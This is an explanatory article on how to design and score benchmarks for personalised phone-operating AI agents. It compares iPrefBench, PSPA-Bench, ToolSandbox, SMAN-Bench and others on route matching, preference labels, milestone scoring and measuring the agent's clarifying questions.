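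When the evidence for an inferable detail was weak or mixed, the reviewers changed the history until it supported a clear preference. For example, if Jordan's log had four dinners at one restaurant and three at each of two others, the reviewers would have had to add or change visits until one restaurant was clearly the favourite.

With the changes, a wrong answer is the agent's fault. Without them, the designers would have had to pick one of several reasonable restaurants as the correct answer, and some of the differences between agents would have been luck. The clear split also makes it possible to tell whether a question was necessary.

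The changes remove mixed histories, which real users often have. A good assistant would notice a mixed history and either check with the user or choose something safe, but a benchmark that repairs every such history can't test this. It also favours agents that copy the most frequent past choice, at least in tasks where nothing has changed. If Jordan eats at one restaurant 60% of the time, a quick "the usual place?" would be reasonable, but iPrefBench counts a question about an inferable detail as unnecessary.

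A designer could instead keep some of the mixed histories and label them as mixed. In those tasks, the agent would pass if it asked the user or chose any option that the evidence supports.

The ask-only details involve a similar compromise. Where possible, the reviewers chose values that differ from the app's defaults, so that an agent can't succeed by leaving the form unchanged. This helps catch agents that didn't notice there was a choice to make. But people often want the defaults, so the benchmark probably overstates the harm of accepting them.

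Even a clear pattern in a user's past choices may not fit the current occasion. In one task, Jordan asks for a table at a nice Japanese restaurant, and the expected answer includes bar seating because Jordan usually chooses it at such places. The three bookings that Ning and colleagues print as evidence are all for two people, but this dinner is for three. Three friends at a bar have to talk while sitting in a row, so Jordan might well prefer a table. A designer should check that the past bookings resemble this one in the ways that matter before treating the seating as settled.

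### When the history no longer applies

Ning and colleagues wrote 34 of their tasks to test whether agents notice that a past pattern doesn't hold. They call these changes perturbations.

| What changes | Tasks | Example | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction contradicts the habit | 11 | A user who normally takes cheap rides asks for a premium one | Lower personalisation scores than on the whole benchmark |
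| The user's recent choices differ from older ones | 10 | Mostly window seats in the past, aisle seats in recent months | Lower personalisation scores than on the whole benchmark |
| The preferred option is unavailable | 13 | The steak the user wants is missing from the shop | 2.3 times as many questions, and better scores on ask-only details for every agent |

When the instruction or the preference changed, agents' scores for completing the required operations did not fall in the same way. The agents could still use the apps but made the wrong choices. The groups are small, so in the group of ten, one task changes the success rate by ten percentage points. Ning and colleagues also compare each group with the whole benchmark rather than with unchanged versions of the same tasks, so some of the difference could come from the tasks themselves.

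The expected value is easiest to justify when the instruction contradicts the habit, because the user has just said what they want. The designer only has to judge how far the exception extends. If Ben asks for a hot curry tonight, he has set aside his dislike of spice, but he presumably still wants a restaurant nearby.

A change in the user's preference is harder to establish. In one task, Jordan says "Start recording my usual morning workout". The history contains many morning runs, so an agent started recording a run. But the expected answer is a ride, because Jordan had switched to cycling over the past month. The log shows five early rides on the same coastal route in 12 days.

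With a real person, those rides might be a new habit or a spell of good weather. Someone labelling real recordings would need a rule for how many recent choices amount to a change in preference, and would sometimes get it wrong. iPrefBench avoids this uncertainty because its designers can add events to the log, change what the apps display and update the hidden profile to match.

An inferable detail can become ask-only when an option is unavailable. Jordan asks the agent to replace an insulated tumbler, and the log shows that the old one was cream. While cream is in stock, the agent can infer the colour. Once cream has sold out, the agent has to ask which other colour would do, because only the simulated user knows that the answer is black. One agent bought a pink tumbler and didn't mention the difference. The designer therefore has to recheck the detail's label whenever the state of the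 phone changes.

This may also be why agents asked more questions in these tasks. An agent can see an empty search result on the screen, but nothing there shows that it doesn't know how many people are coming to dinner.

### Deciding between one answer, several and none

None of these benchmarks gives a general rule for how much can be inferred from the evidence. The procedure below combines their methods with the test based on acceptable actions.

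1. **Read the instruction.** If it states the detail, use that value, whatever the history suggests. An exception overrides only the habit that it mentions.
2. **List the available options.** Leave out anything closed, sold out or impossible in this state of the phone.
3. **Collect the relevant past choices, with the alternatives the user had at the time.** Set aside accidental taps, purchases for other people and defaults that the user never touched. Give extra weight to refusals, and to choices that cost the user something, such as a longer wait.
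4. **Compare recent choices with older ones.** If they differ and the recent ones are few, treat the evidence as mixed.
5. **Ask several annotators which options this user would accept.** Give them the history and the options but not the intended answer, and let them say that they can't tell.
6. **Repeat the exercise with another user's history.** If the answers stay the same, the step probably doesn't depend on the user.

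If the annotators agree on one option and reject the rest, the detail has one expected value. If they agree on a boundary, such as "anything mild", every option inside it should pass. If they disagree or can't tell, the answer can't be inferred from the history. The designer can then make the detail ask-only and give the simulated user a definite wish. If the user wouldn't care, the detail needs no personalisation criterion.

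Suppose Ben says "order me dinner", and his history contains ten dinners. All were mild, although half the dishes on offer were spicy. Seven came from the same noodle restaurant, and the other three from different places nearby.

| Detail | Evidence | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | All ten orders went to his flat, including some he placed from work | One answer: his flat |
| Spice | Ten mild dinners, with plenty of spicy dishes available | Several answers: any mild dish |
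| Restaurant | Seven orders from one place, three from others nearby | Several answers: any nearby restaurant |
| Number of portions | Between one and four, with no pattern | None in the history: the agent must ask |
| Paper napkins | He has never changed the default | None: no criterion |

The restaurant is the most debatable row. If Ben had said "order my usual dinner", seven orders out of ten would be enough to identify the noodle restaurant as the one he meant. He didn't say "usual", so a designer who accepts only the noodle restaurant would fail an agent for ordering from somewhere else, which Ben himself does three times in ten.

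How much agreement to require should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Ben can put up with the wrong noodles for an evening. But if only one past order had a note about a peanut allergy, that should be enough to rule out every dish with peanuts.

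## Scoring the steps when several paths are acceptable

Once a designer knows which choices Ben would accept, a scorer has to measure how far the agent got. If there were only one route to dinner, the scorer could count the completed steps. With several routes, it must first identify which one the agent was following to tell which steps are missing. Ben may also care which route the agent took.

### Why the final screen is not enough

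Scoring only the result avoids the problem, but it can miss whether the agent followed the instruction. Yang, Wang and colleagues give an example in *ProBench*, a benchmark of phone tasks, in which agents are told to buy the cheapest wireless mouse. One agent sorts the search results by price and takes the cheapest. Another picks any mouse. Both finish on a purchase screen that shows a wireless mouse, so a judge that sees only the last screen passes both.

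In ProBench, the final screenshot is enough to judge 149 tasks. The other 68 also need evidence of earlier steps, such as applying a filter, so software describes each tap in words and an LLM judge reads the descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, was the best of the ten tested and succeeded on 45.6% of the first group and 27.9% of the second. The groups contain different tasks, so part of the gap may come from difficulty unrelated to the earlier steps.

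The mouse example also shows how easily a designer can require too many steps. The user asked for the lowest price, and sorting the results is only one way to find it. An agent could instead scroll through every result, compare the prices and buy the cheapest mouse. A step should have its own mark if every acceptable run has to include it, or if this particular user wants the task done that way.

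### How PSPA-Bench matches a run to a route

Nie and colleagues score the steps themselves. Their task decomposition graph allows any route from start to end, so they first match the trace to one of those routes:

1. A language model maps each action in the trace to the step it fulfils, or to no step.
2. For each route, software counts the steps that at least one action fulfils. It chooses the route with the highest count.
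3. If two routes tie, it prefers the one with more completed flexible steps. If they still tie, it prefers the shorter route, and then the route whose matched steps appear earliest in the trace.

Let m(a) be the step that the language model assigns to action a. The chosen route P* is the route P that maximises

Σ 1[m(a) = u for some action a in the trace], summed over every step u on P

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

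Nie and colleagues compute two scores from the chosen route and average each over all the tasks. The A-process ratio (APR) is the number of completed steps divided by the number of steps on the route. The P-process ratio (PPR), the benchmark's personalisation score, is the same fraction for the flexible steps alone.

The formula does not account for the order of actions or penalise actions that match no step. An agent that ordered Ben's dinner and then ordered a second one by mistake would keep full marks. Nie and colleagues measure time and cost separately, which would reveal some wasted effort but not whether it did any harm.

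### The restaurant search, scored

The filter route in the dining checklist has seven steps. Four are flexible (opening the app, searching by restaurant type, setting the filters and selecting a restaurant), and three are fixed (entering the search page, opening the restaurant's page and checking the recommended dishes). The keyword route replaces searching by type and setting the filters with a single keyword search, so it has six steps, three of them flexible.

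These counts don't treat "Set Conditions", the heading above the two alternatives, as a step. The checklist gives the heading its own checkbox, so it could also count as one. The filter route would then have eight steps, five of them flexible.

Suppose Ben's agent searches for noodle restaurants and completes the rest of the filter route, except for setting the distance filter. If each step counts separately, it has completed six of the seven steps, so its APR is 0.86, and three of the four flexible steps, so its PPR is 0.75.

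The strict rule about prerequisites in the judge's prompt lowers the score considerably. Without the filter, the agent hasn't finished either version of Set Conditions, so neither selecting a restaurant nor the two steps after it count. Only opening the app, entering the search page and searching by type still count. APR falls to 3/7, or 0.43, and PPR to 2/4.

The published formula has no rule about prerequisites, so anyone reproducing the benchmark needs to know which version produced a score. A prerequisite rule makes sense when a later step is impossible without an earlier one, as when an agent must open the app before it can open a restaurant's page. But this agent reached the restaurant's page without applying the filter, which Ben wanted but the app didn't require. The prompt treats preferences and requirements the same way, so the agent loses credit for four of the seven steps because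 it missed one preference.

Another difficulty is that both routes begin with a search. When the agent types "noodle restaurant", the language model could match this to the type search on the filter route or to the keyword search on the keyword route. If it chooses the keyword search, the agent counts as having completed all six steps of the keyword route but only five of the filter route. The software then chooses the keyword route and gives the same run full marks.

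| Run | Step assigned to the search | Formula alone (APR, PPR) | With the prerequisite rule (APR, PPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step on the filter route | Search by type | 7/7, 4/4 | 7/7, 4/4 |
| Everything except the filter | Search by type | 6/7, 3/4 | 3/7, 2/4 |
| Everything except the filter | Keyword search | 6/6, 3/3 | 6/6, 3/3 |
| Opens the app and stops | None | 1/6, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/3 |

The two middle rows describe the same behaviour. The language model usually agrees with human annotators about which actions happened, but that doesn't help much when one action fits two steps. A designer can prevent this by defining steps that don't overlap. For instance, the keyword route could require the agent to go straight from the search results to a restaurant without opening the filter menu. The scorer would then need a separate way to mark when the agent forgot a filter the user wanted.

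In the last row, the agent completed one flexible step on each route. Because the routes tie, the score is based on the shorter one. The agent only opened the app, yet its personalisation score is twice its overall score.

### What the matching rule favours

The software favours longer routes because it compares the number of matched steps rather than the share. The effect is small for the two dining routes, which differ by one step, but it could be larger in an app that lets Ana repeat a past order.

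Suppose the full route to dinner has nine steps and the repeat-order route has four, with the same first and last steps. Ana's agent opens the app, completes five more steps of the full route and finds that the restaurant is closed. It then goes to her past orders, chooses one and places the order. It has completed all four steps of the short route and seven of the nine on the long one. The software selects the long route for scoring and reports 7/9, or 0.78, even though the agent ordered dinner by a valid path.

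Choosing the route by the share of its steps matched would instead favour short routes, since two steps of a three-step route would beat six steps of a ten-step route. A safer rule would be to check first whether the agent completed any route in full. The number of matched steps would then be used only to choose between unfinished routes, where there is no obviously right answer.

The tie-break tends to raise the personalisation score. When two routes have equally many matched steps, the software chooses the one with more completed flexible steps, which Nie and colleagues justify by saying that those steps better reflect personalisation. If both routes contain the same number of flexible steps, this always selects the one with the higher PPR. Completed flexible steps therefore affect both the choice of route and the score.

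The same rule can also lower the score of an agent that has finished a route. Suppose a run matches five steps on each of two routes. The shorter route has five steps, two of them flexible, so the agent has finished it. The longer route has seven steps, five of them flexible, and the agent has completed three of the flexible ones. The software selects the longer route because the run matches more flexible steps there. It reports an APR of 5/7 and a PPR of 3/5, when the finished route would have given 1 for both. Checking for a finished route first would solve this problem too.

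The software also accepts every route for every user, which is a more serious consequence for a personalised benchmark. If Ben wants to see everything nearby before he chooses his dinner, the agent shouldn't use a keyword search. An agent that does still completes the keyword route and gets 6/6 and 3/3, so its personalisation score is perfect even though it ignored his preference.

The designer could fix this by removing the routes a user would reject, then matching the trace against those that remain. With only the filter route left for Ben, the keyword agent would match five of the seven steps and two of the four flexible steps. For a user who doesn't mind how the agent searches, both routes would stay. This takes one extra label for each user and route, but the designer needs evidence that Ben objects to keyword searches and doesn't just happen to use filters.

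### How well the scores agree with people

Nie and colleagues compared APR with two simpler automatic measures on 25 tasks, all carried out by one agent, M3A. Outside annotators rated how much of each task the agent had completed, and the researchers checked how closely each measure followed those ratings.

| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with human ratings | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
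| APR | Completed steps on the best-matching route | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| Task completion ratio | Completed actions on one reference path | 0.47 | 0.062 |

The third measure recorded only success or failure, so an agent that stopped just before the end scored the same as one that never started.

The sample is only 25 tasks, but the difference between the two measures is large. A rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.89 to 0.98 for APR and 0.09 to 0.73 for the reference-path measure. The root-mean-square error is about 0.07 for APR and 0.25 for the reference-path measure. Nie and colleagues report that almost all the APR values were within 0.05 of the human rating, so a few must have been considerably further off to produce an error of about 0.07.

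This is good evidence that counting steps on the best-matching route measures progress better than comparing a run with one recorded path. It isn't evidence about personalisation, because the annotators judged how much of the task was completed, not whether the user would have been satisfied, and the comparison didn't include PPR. An annotator could reasonably give a high completion rating to an agent that found Ben an expensive, spicy restaurant and looked through its menu, even though Ben might rate it poorly.

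### The results for 11 agents

Nie and colleagues tested 11 agents, four of which were language models with little added machinery. The highest APR was 0.695 on low-complexity tasks and 0.468 on high-complexity ones, both from Mobile-Agent E. Its PPR was 0.621 and 0.435. A language model with a separate reasoning stage had a marginally higher PPR on the low-complexity tasks, at 0.624. (The paper describes the clarity of these instructions as high in one place and medium in another.)

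Giving the model a text description of the screen made by far the largest difference. The basic model, which worked from screenshots alone, had an APR of 0.002 and a PPR of zero. With the phone's accessibility tree, which describes the buttons and other screen elements in text, it reached an APR of 0.625 and a PPR of 0.586. More elaborate designs added little. Mobile-Agent E's APR was seven points higher than the accessibility-tree version's, but it took three times as long and cost 19 times as much per task.

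These results are for old systems. Nie and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025, as examples of the underlying models. The results show how the benchmark separates weak agents, but current agents may do much better.

The gap between the two scores is also hard to interpret. If acting on preferences were the harder part, PPR should be clearly lower than APR. On the simplest tasks it usually is, by four to eight points for the ten agents that could use the phone. On the most complex tasks, PPR is lower for some agents and higher for others, such as AppAgent, which has an APR of 0.373 and a PPR of 0.402. An early failure alone can produce this pattern, because opening the app makes up a larger share of the flexible steps than of all the steps.

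An average of 0.468 also doesn't show how often an agent finished its tasks. An agent that completes nearly half of every task could get this score without ever getting Ben his dinner. An agent that finishes 47 tasks in a hundred and never starts the rest would score about the same, but Ben would get dinner about every other evening.

### Milestones and forbidden events

A scorer can also check only the events that matter, without prescribing a route. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early version of this method for agents that call software functions instead of tapping a screen. The designer lists events that must happen, called milestones, and events that must not, called minefields.

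In one task, the user wants to send a message, but the phone's mobile connection is off. The agent has to turn on the connection and look up the contact, in either order. It then has to send the message, after which the message database must contain the right text and number. These milestones form a directed graph, as in PSPA-Bench, but the arrows show only the required order. Every milestone is compulsory, whereas in PSPA-Bench the agent needs only the steps on one route.

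Software rates how closely each moment in the run resembles each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then tries every way of assigning the milestones to moments that respects the required order, and keeps the best average:

milestone score = max over f of (1/n) × Σ sim(vᵢ, f(vᵢ))

Here n is the number of milestones, vᵢ is a milestone and f(vᵢ) is the moment assigned to it. The final score is zero if any minefield matches, and the milestone score otherwise.

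For Ben's dinner, the milestones could be that the basket contains a mild dish, the delivery address is his flat, and an order is placed after both. It wouldn't matter whether the agent used a keyword or a filter. An agent that filled the basket and set the address but never ordered would score 2/3. For a user with a peanut allergy, the designer could add a minefield for any order containing peanuts. An agent that triggered it would score zero, even if it reached every milestone.

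Minefields fill a gap in PSPA-Bench's scoring, which doesn't penalise harmful extra actions. But they need exact definitions, because any similarity above zero counts as a match. A loosely worded minefield for "peanut noodles" could void a run because the agent ordered plain noodles.

Penalising forbidden actions can also reward an agent for doing nothing. ToolSandbox includes a group of tasks that the agent should recognise as impossible, with minefields (forbidden events) for calling functions on invented information. The small model Mistral 7B scored 76.8 on this group and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although Mistral averaged only 29.8 over the whole benchmark, compared with 73.0 for GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues describe the weak models' high scores on this group as a side effect of their poor performance, since models like Mistral struggle to recognise when to call a function. Similarly, an agent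 that never opens the delivery app will never order food containing peanuts, so a designer should read scores for forbidden events alongside scores for required ones.

The method takes a lot of expert work. One specialist wrote the 1,032 scenarios, a second attempted the tasks to check them, and at least four rounds of tests with agents followed. Lu and colleagues say the effort of writing milestones, particularly compulsory intermediate ones, makes the benchmark hard to expand. A personalised version would need more milestones, because the mild dish is a milestone for Ben but not for Ana.

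### Letting the agent explore recorded routes

*SMAN-Bench* accepts several routes by merging recorded ones into a graph. It joins two screens if they offer nearly the same actions and look alike, or if their buttons hold the same values. Two browsers that show results for the same search can therefore count as one point in the graph. An agent can move freely through the graph and succeeds if it reaches an accepted final page.

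The benchmark scores intermediate steps using the details in the instruction. For a request to buy a MacBook Pro M4 with 16GB of memory, 512GB of storage and a Midnight finish, it treats the model, the memory and storage, and the finish as three slots. The agent has to choose the right value for each slot on the corresponding page.

A personalised benchmark could do the same with values from the user profile. Ben's slots might be "mild" and "nearby", and the agent would earn a mark only by choosing dishes and restaurants that match. This would remove a weakness of the PSPA-Bench dining checklist, where the judge may not know which cuisine or price the user wanted.

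A graph built from recordings can't contain the results of every possible search, so SMAN-Bench supplies a fixed pool of search terms for the instructions and treats anything else as invalid. If the pool for Ben's task contained "noodle soup" but not "ramen", a sensible search for "ramen" would fail.

SMAN-Bench also scored the same models on single recorded paths. On the simpler tasks, allowing several paths raised the success rate in nine of 15 combinations of model and agent framework, lowered it in five and left it at zero in one. GPT-4o in the Mobile-Agent-v2 framework rose from 13.5% to 25.5%, while Qwen-VL-Max in AppAgent fell from 20.5% to 12.6%.

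An agent can score lower on the multi-path test, even though it accepts more routes, because the two tests also treat mistakes differently. The single-path test shows the agent the correct earlier steps at each point, even if it got them wrong, while the multi-path test makes it continue from wherever its own actions have led. Some agents gain more from the extra routes than they lose from their earlier mistakes, and others don't. Comparing the two scores therefore can't show how much a single reference path understates an agent's ability.

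*MobiBench* is better suited to that question because it changes only the set of accepted actions. It keeps one default path and lists the other valid actions at each screen. If the agent chooses any valid action, the step is correct and the benchmark moves on to the next screen of the default path, even if the agent chose an alternative. Scoring the same agents against the default actions alone understated their performance by up to 16.09 percentage points.

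The drawback of this control is that no agent ever follows an alternative route. If Ben's agent opens the filter menu and the default path uses a keyword search, MobiBench can accept the tap, but the next screen will show the keyword results, so the agent never gets to set the distance. This does little harm when any route will do, but it makes the design unsuitable for a user who wants a particular route, because the benchmark can test only the choice of route and not the steps that follow.

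How many routes a graph needs depends on how much agents vary. *ColorBench* compared the same tasks on a physical phone and on its graph, and found that the models visited a limited range of screens and paths, so a finite graph could stand in for the phone reasonably well. The graph also includes mistakes that models made, which lets an agent go wrong and recover. Both the range of paths and the recorded mistakes depend on the models in the study, and a newer agent may take steps that nobody recorded.

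Even with the right paths defined, the scorer needs to allow small differences within them. *ElderBench* accepts a tap within 50 pixels of the recorded one and uses approximate matching for typed text. Approximate matching is useful for spelling, but text that expresses a preference needs a stricter check because the preference can depend on one word. For example, "noodle soup" and "hot noodle soup" are similar strings, but only the first is a safe search for Ben.

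### When the user cares about the path

Most of these designs accept any path that completes the task. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, study users who also care which path is taken. They compare a privacy-first user with a utility-first user, who both give the agent the same instruction on the same starting screen. The privacy-first user refuses unnecessary permissions, turns off tracking and logs out afterwards, while the utility-first user accepts the default settings and takes the most direct route.

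Lin and colleagues collected two runs for each of 151 tasks, one for each kind of user. The tasks include food delivery, shopping, payments and browsing. Eight annotators played both kinds of user, following written rules for each. Every pair of runs had to contain at least one action that clearly distinguished the two users. The 302 runs contain about 8,200 steps, an average of 27 per run.

These steps are preference-determined by the test of acceptable actions. When an app asks for permission to read the phone's location, one user would accept only "deny" and the other would be happy with "allow". The users can also differ on whether a step should happen at all. At the end of the order, the agent should log out for one user and stop without logging out for the other. A scorer that accepts either route for either user would give full marks to an agent that did the opposite of what each of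 them wanted.

A final-state check can test some of these preferences. The phone's permission settings show whether the agent allowed access, and the app shows whether it logged out. A benchmark needs the trace of the agent's actions to score preferences that leave no evidence in the final state. For example, an agent that browsed normally and then deleted the history may finish on the same screen as one that used a private window, even though the websites received different information.

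Lin and colleagues' simplest measure, the step success rate, is the average share of steps that match the recorded run for the same kind of user. Despite its name, it isn't the share of tasks completed. They also compare the protective actions and the convenient but less private actions in the agent's run with those in the recorded one, and calculate one score for wanted behaviour (protective actions for the privacy-first user, convenient ones for the utility-first user) and another for unwanted behaviour. Finally, they run the agent twice on each task, changing only the user, and check whether the two runs differ in the expected direction.

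The table gives the results for a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after different kinds of training.

| Training | Steps matching the recorded run | Wanted behaviour (higher is better) | Unwanted behaviour (lower is better) | Tasks where the two runs differed as expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 40.7 | 83.7 | 48.1% |
| Imitating the recorded runs | 65.2% | 36.9 | 34.7 | 59.3% |
| Standard preference training | 65.3% | 31.9 | 30.7 | 59.3% |
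| Lin and colleagues' method | 65.6% | 46.2 | 22.7 | 66.7% |

Across all seven trained versions of the model, the share of matching steps varied by only 1.5 percentage points, from 64.1% to 65.6%, while the score for wanted behaviour varied by more than 15 points. A benchmark that reported only the share of matching steps would have shown no real difference between agents that treated their users quite differently.

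Most steps in a run are the same for both users. In a 27-step run with two privacy decisions, an agent that gets both decisions wrong can still match 25 steps, or 93%. APR would have the same problem on a long task. PPR is meant to prevent this by counting the flexible steps separately, but it only works if those steps depend on the user.

The untrained model's results show why a benchmark should also measure unwanted behaviour. The model scored higher for wanted behaviour than the one trained to imitate the recordings, but it behaved much the same for everyone. It scored 65.3 for convenient, less private actions when the user wanted them, and 88.9 when the user didn't. An agent that always allows everything will satisfy utility-first users without adapting to them.

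Lin and colleagues' training method includes a way to compare two runs of different lengths, which scorers also need to do. Standard preference training, known as direct preference optimization, uses pairs of outputs to teach a model to favour the better one. To line up two phone runs step by step, Lin and colleagues add placeholders to the shorter one wherever the longer one has an extra step. They then give more weight to steps where the two users' behaviour differs strongly, and ignore positions where the preferred run has only a placeholder.

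A scorer could reuse the weights, so that refusing a permission counts for more than tapping the search box, but it shouldn't skip placeholders. For the utility-first user, a placeholder marks a point where the agent should do nothing, so a scorer that skips it can't penalise an agent for logging the user out.

The results are encouraging for the method, but the test was small. Every percentage in the last column is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests 27 test tasks. The next best method scored 63.0%, so the lead is a single task. The agent was also given the type of user in its input and didn't have to infer it from a history. Real people are less consistent than the two types. For example, someone might refuse every location request but stay logged in to everything.

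Lin and colleagues group ordering dinner with shopping and other transactions. The two users mostly take the same route through these tasks but differ on choices such as whether to reuse stored details or accept a recommendation. Preferences were hardest to follow in this group. Agents trained with the researchers' method matched 72.2% of the recorded steps, the highest of the three groups, but scored only 37.4 for wanted behaviour, the lowest.

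### Scoring a preferred path without copying it

Lin and colleagues record one run for each kind of user, which gives two reference paths instead of one. This is an improvement, but an agent can still be marked down for taking an acceptable path that wasn't recorded. For example, a privacy-first agent can protect its user by opening a private window at the start or by declining each tracking request as it appears. If the recorded run contains only one of these, an agent that does the other gets a lower step success rate.

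Yang and colleagues' *FingerTip 20K* has a similar problem because it rewards an agent for actions that resemble the user's past ones. Human checkers decide separately whether the agent succeeded, but the similarity score gives every resemblance equal weight, so copying Ben's habit of opening a menu twice counts as much as using the filter he cares about.

A designer can avoid this by writing down what the user cares about on the way to the result and checking only that. For the privacy-first user, the checks might be that the app never had access to the phone's location and that no account was logged in at the end. If Ben wants to see what is nearby before choosing, the check is that the agent applied a distance limit before it selected the restaurant. Setting the limit through the filter menu, a map or a slider would pass, and a keyword search without any limit would fail.

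Measures of efficiency need the same adjustment. SMAN-Bench divides the number of steps an agent took by the smallest number recorded for the task, and FingerTip 20K fails any run that takes more than 2.5 times as many steps as the user's own. Only FingerTip 20K's rule takes the user into account. If the shortest recorded run came from someone who accepts every default, an agent that declines tracking, refuses two permissions and logs out will look inefficient, even though those four steps are part of the task for a privacy-first user. The minimum should be the shortest run that the user in question would accept.

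## Scoring the result and the questions the agent asked

If Ben cares only about what arrives, a designer can check the result and ignore the steps the agent took. The designer then lists the properties of a good result rather than every way of searching for noodles. The designer also needs a way to tell whether the agent asked Ben for information it couldn't have known otherwise.

### Criteria for a restaurant booking

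iPrefBench, which Ning and colleagues published in October 2026, scores results in this way. Its 130 tasks, all for Jordan Avery, use 26 apps. A task has an average of 2.09 completion criteria and 2.87 personalisation criteria. Of the personalisation criteria, 1.98 concern inferable details and 0.89 concern ask-only details.

When Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the criteria are roughly as follows.

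| Criterion | Type | Where the agent finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a reservation | Completion | Instruction |
| The restaurant is Jordan's usual one | Personalisation | Activity history |
| The time is the one Jordan wants | Personalisation | Only by asking |
| The party size is right | Personalisation | Only by asking |

None of these depends on how the agent found the restaurant, whether by searching for its name, opening a past booking or scrolling through a list.

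Suppose Jordan wants a table for four at the usual restaurant at 7:30, and the agent books the right restaurant and time but only for two people. It meets the completion criterion and two of the three personalisation criteria, so it scores 100% for completion and 67% for personalisation. The task still counts as a failure because success requires meeting every criterion.

An LLM judge marks each criterion from the trace, with access to the hidden user profile and the facts about the occasion. It is instructed to follow the wording of the criterion even if the user's request seems to demand more. This should make the marking more consistent, but the judge won't check for anything the criteria omit. The four criteria above don't mention the date, for example, so a booking for the wrong day could pass unless the full list covers it. A check on the date belongs with the completion criteria, because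 Jordan's instruction includes the date.

### What seven agents scored

Ning and colleagues gave each agent the whole activity history and up to 50 steps per task. All the figures are percentages.

| Agent | Success rate | Completion | Personalisation | Inferable details | Ask-only details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 76.3 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 64.8 | 74.2 | 41.5 |
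| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 40.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 63.9 | 73.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 58.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 55.1 | 67.5 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 62.1 | 29.4 |

Every agent was better at operating the apps than at choosing for Jordan. Claude Opus 5 met on average 91.6% of a task's completion criteria and 69.4% of its personalisation criteria, but it met every criterion in only 62 of the 130 tasks. Better operation of the apps did not always mean more successful tasks, as Kimi K3 scored seven points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on completion but had the same success rate.

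Every agent scored lower on ask-only details than on inferable ones, by 25 to 46 points. Some of this gap may come from the tasks, since only 76 of them contain an ask-only detail. But the agents also rarely asked questions, sending the simulated user between 0.08 and 0.35 messages per task. Even Claude Opus 5 sent only about one message every three tasks.

The table leaves out models trained specifically to operate phones. Some couldn't process the whole history. MAI-UI-8B could, but it produced so many invalid actions that its completion score was 16.9%. Ning and colleagues excluded these models because a low personalisation score would mostly have reflected the models' difficulty with basic actions.

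### Scoring a single tool call

An agent that uses software functions instead of a screen can produce its whole result in one call, and the designer can then score the values in that call. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced IBA-Bench, a benchmark of 6,962 tasks. Of these, 2,280 end in such a call, and the rest ask for text, such as a diet plan. The agent has to work out what the user wants from a long history of invented conversations, most of them unrelated to the task.

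In one task, the user says "Help me order a food delivery." The user prefers Western food and usually spends 20 to 30 yuan. They used to like spicy food but now avoid it because of a cold. The agent fills in eight parameters.

| Parameter | Agent's value | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cuisine | Western | Prefers Western food |
| Price range | Under 30 | Spends 20–30 yuan |
| Flavour | Mild | Avoids spicy food |
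| Dietary restrictions | Non-spicy, no seafood | Avoids spicy food |
| Meal | Lunch | Not scored |
| Restaurant | None | Not scored |
| Quantity | 1 | Not scored |
| Preferred time | None | Not scored |

The agent satisfies all three preferences, so it scores 3/3. Leaving out the other parameters makes sense if the task fixes them or the software only needs a valid value. Scoring them would give the agent personalisation marks for ordering one meal, much as PSPA-Bench gives them for opening the app.

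However, the paper describes the scoring rule in two incompatible ways. In the appendix on how tasks are scored, the personalisation score excludes parameters that the task fixes or that matter only for a valid call. In the appendix on the experiments, the score averages over every required parameter. If all eight parameters here are required, an agent that ignored every preference but filled in the last four correctly would score 0% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

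The printed example follows the first rule, so the second description may be loosely worded. But Song and colleagues report only averages, which don't show which rule produced them. Anyone comparing a new agent with the published scores would need to check the evaluation code.

The example also shows how much the score depends on the list of checks. "Under 30" passes, though it would allow a 12-yuan meal that the user might not want. The agent also added "no seafood", which none of the three listed preferences supports. It lost no marks because the evaluator checks only whether the call satisfies the known preferences. A designer could add a check that evidence supports every restriction in the order.

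Song and colleagues' agent averaged 81.9% across the benchmark, and the best language model without the agent's added components averaged 70.1%. These averages include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with iPrefBench's success rates. The agents in IBA-Bench also have no user to question, so every missing detail has to be inferable.

### When asking is the right step

A question to the user is hard to classify as mandatory or optional, because the need for it depends on what the agent already knows. Ben's past orders don't show how many portions he wants, so an agent ordering his dinner has to ask. If Ana has always ordered one portion, asking her wastes her time. Asking Ben would waste his time too if he had said "order dinner for two", or if the agent had already asked.

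Whether the agent needs to ask a question therefore depends on the instruction, the history and what has happened so far in the run. "Ask how many portions" can't be a fixed step for everyone, but the agent does need to ask Ben, because otherwise it has to guess.

iPrefBench handles this by checking the agent's questions against its inferable and ask-only labels. In the 54 tasks with no ask-only detail, the right number of questions is zero.

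The labels don't cover users who simply like to be asked. Suppose Ana wants to approve every payment. Her agent can work out which card she uses, so asking her about the payment seems unnecessary, but she would be annoyed if it didn't ask. The designer would have to list her approval as something the agent must get.

### Question recall and precision

Ning and colleagues measure the questions with two scores. Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent obtained by asking. Precision is the share of its requests that obtained a new ask-only detail. For each task t, let Dₜ be the set of ask-only details, Cₜ the set of those details that the agent asked about, and Qₜ the list of its requests:

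recall = Σ|Cₜ| / Σ|Dₜ|

precision = Σ|Cₜ| / Σ|Qₜ|

Both sums run over all tasks. An LLM judge first splits the agent's messages into requests. "What time, and for how many people?" is two requests, but "Would you like 7:00, 7:30 or 8:00?" is one, because the user makes only one decision. If the agent asks for the same thing twice, both requests count.

The table applies this to three tasks.

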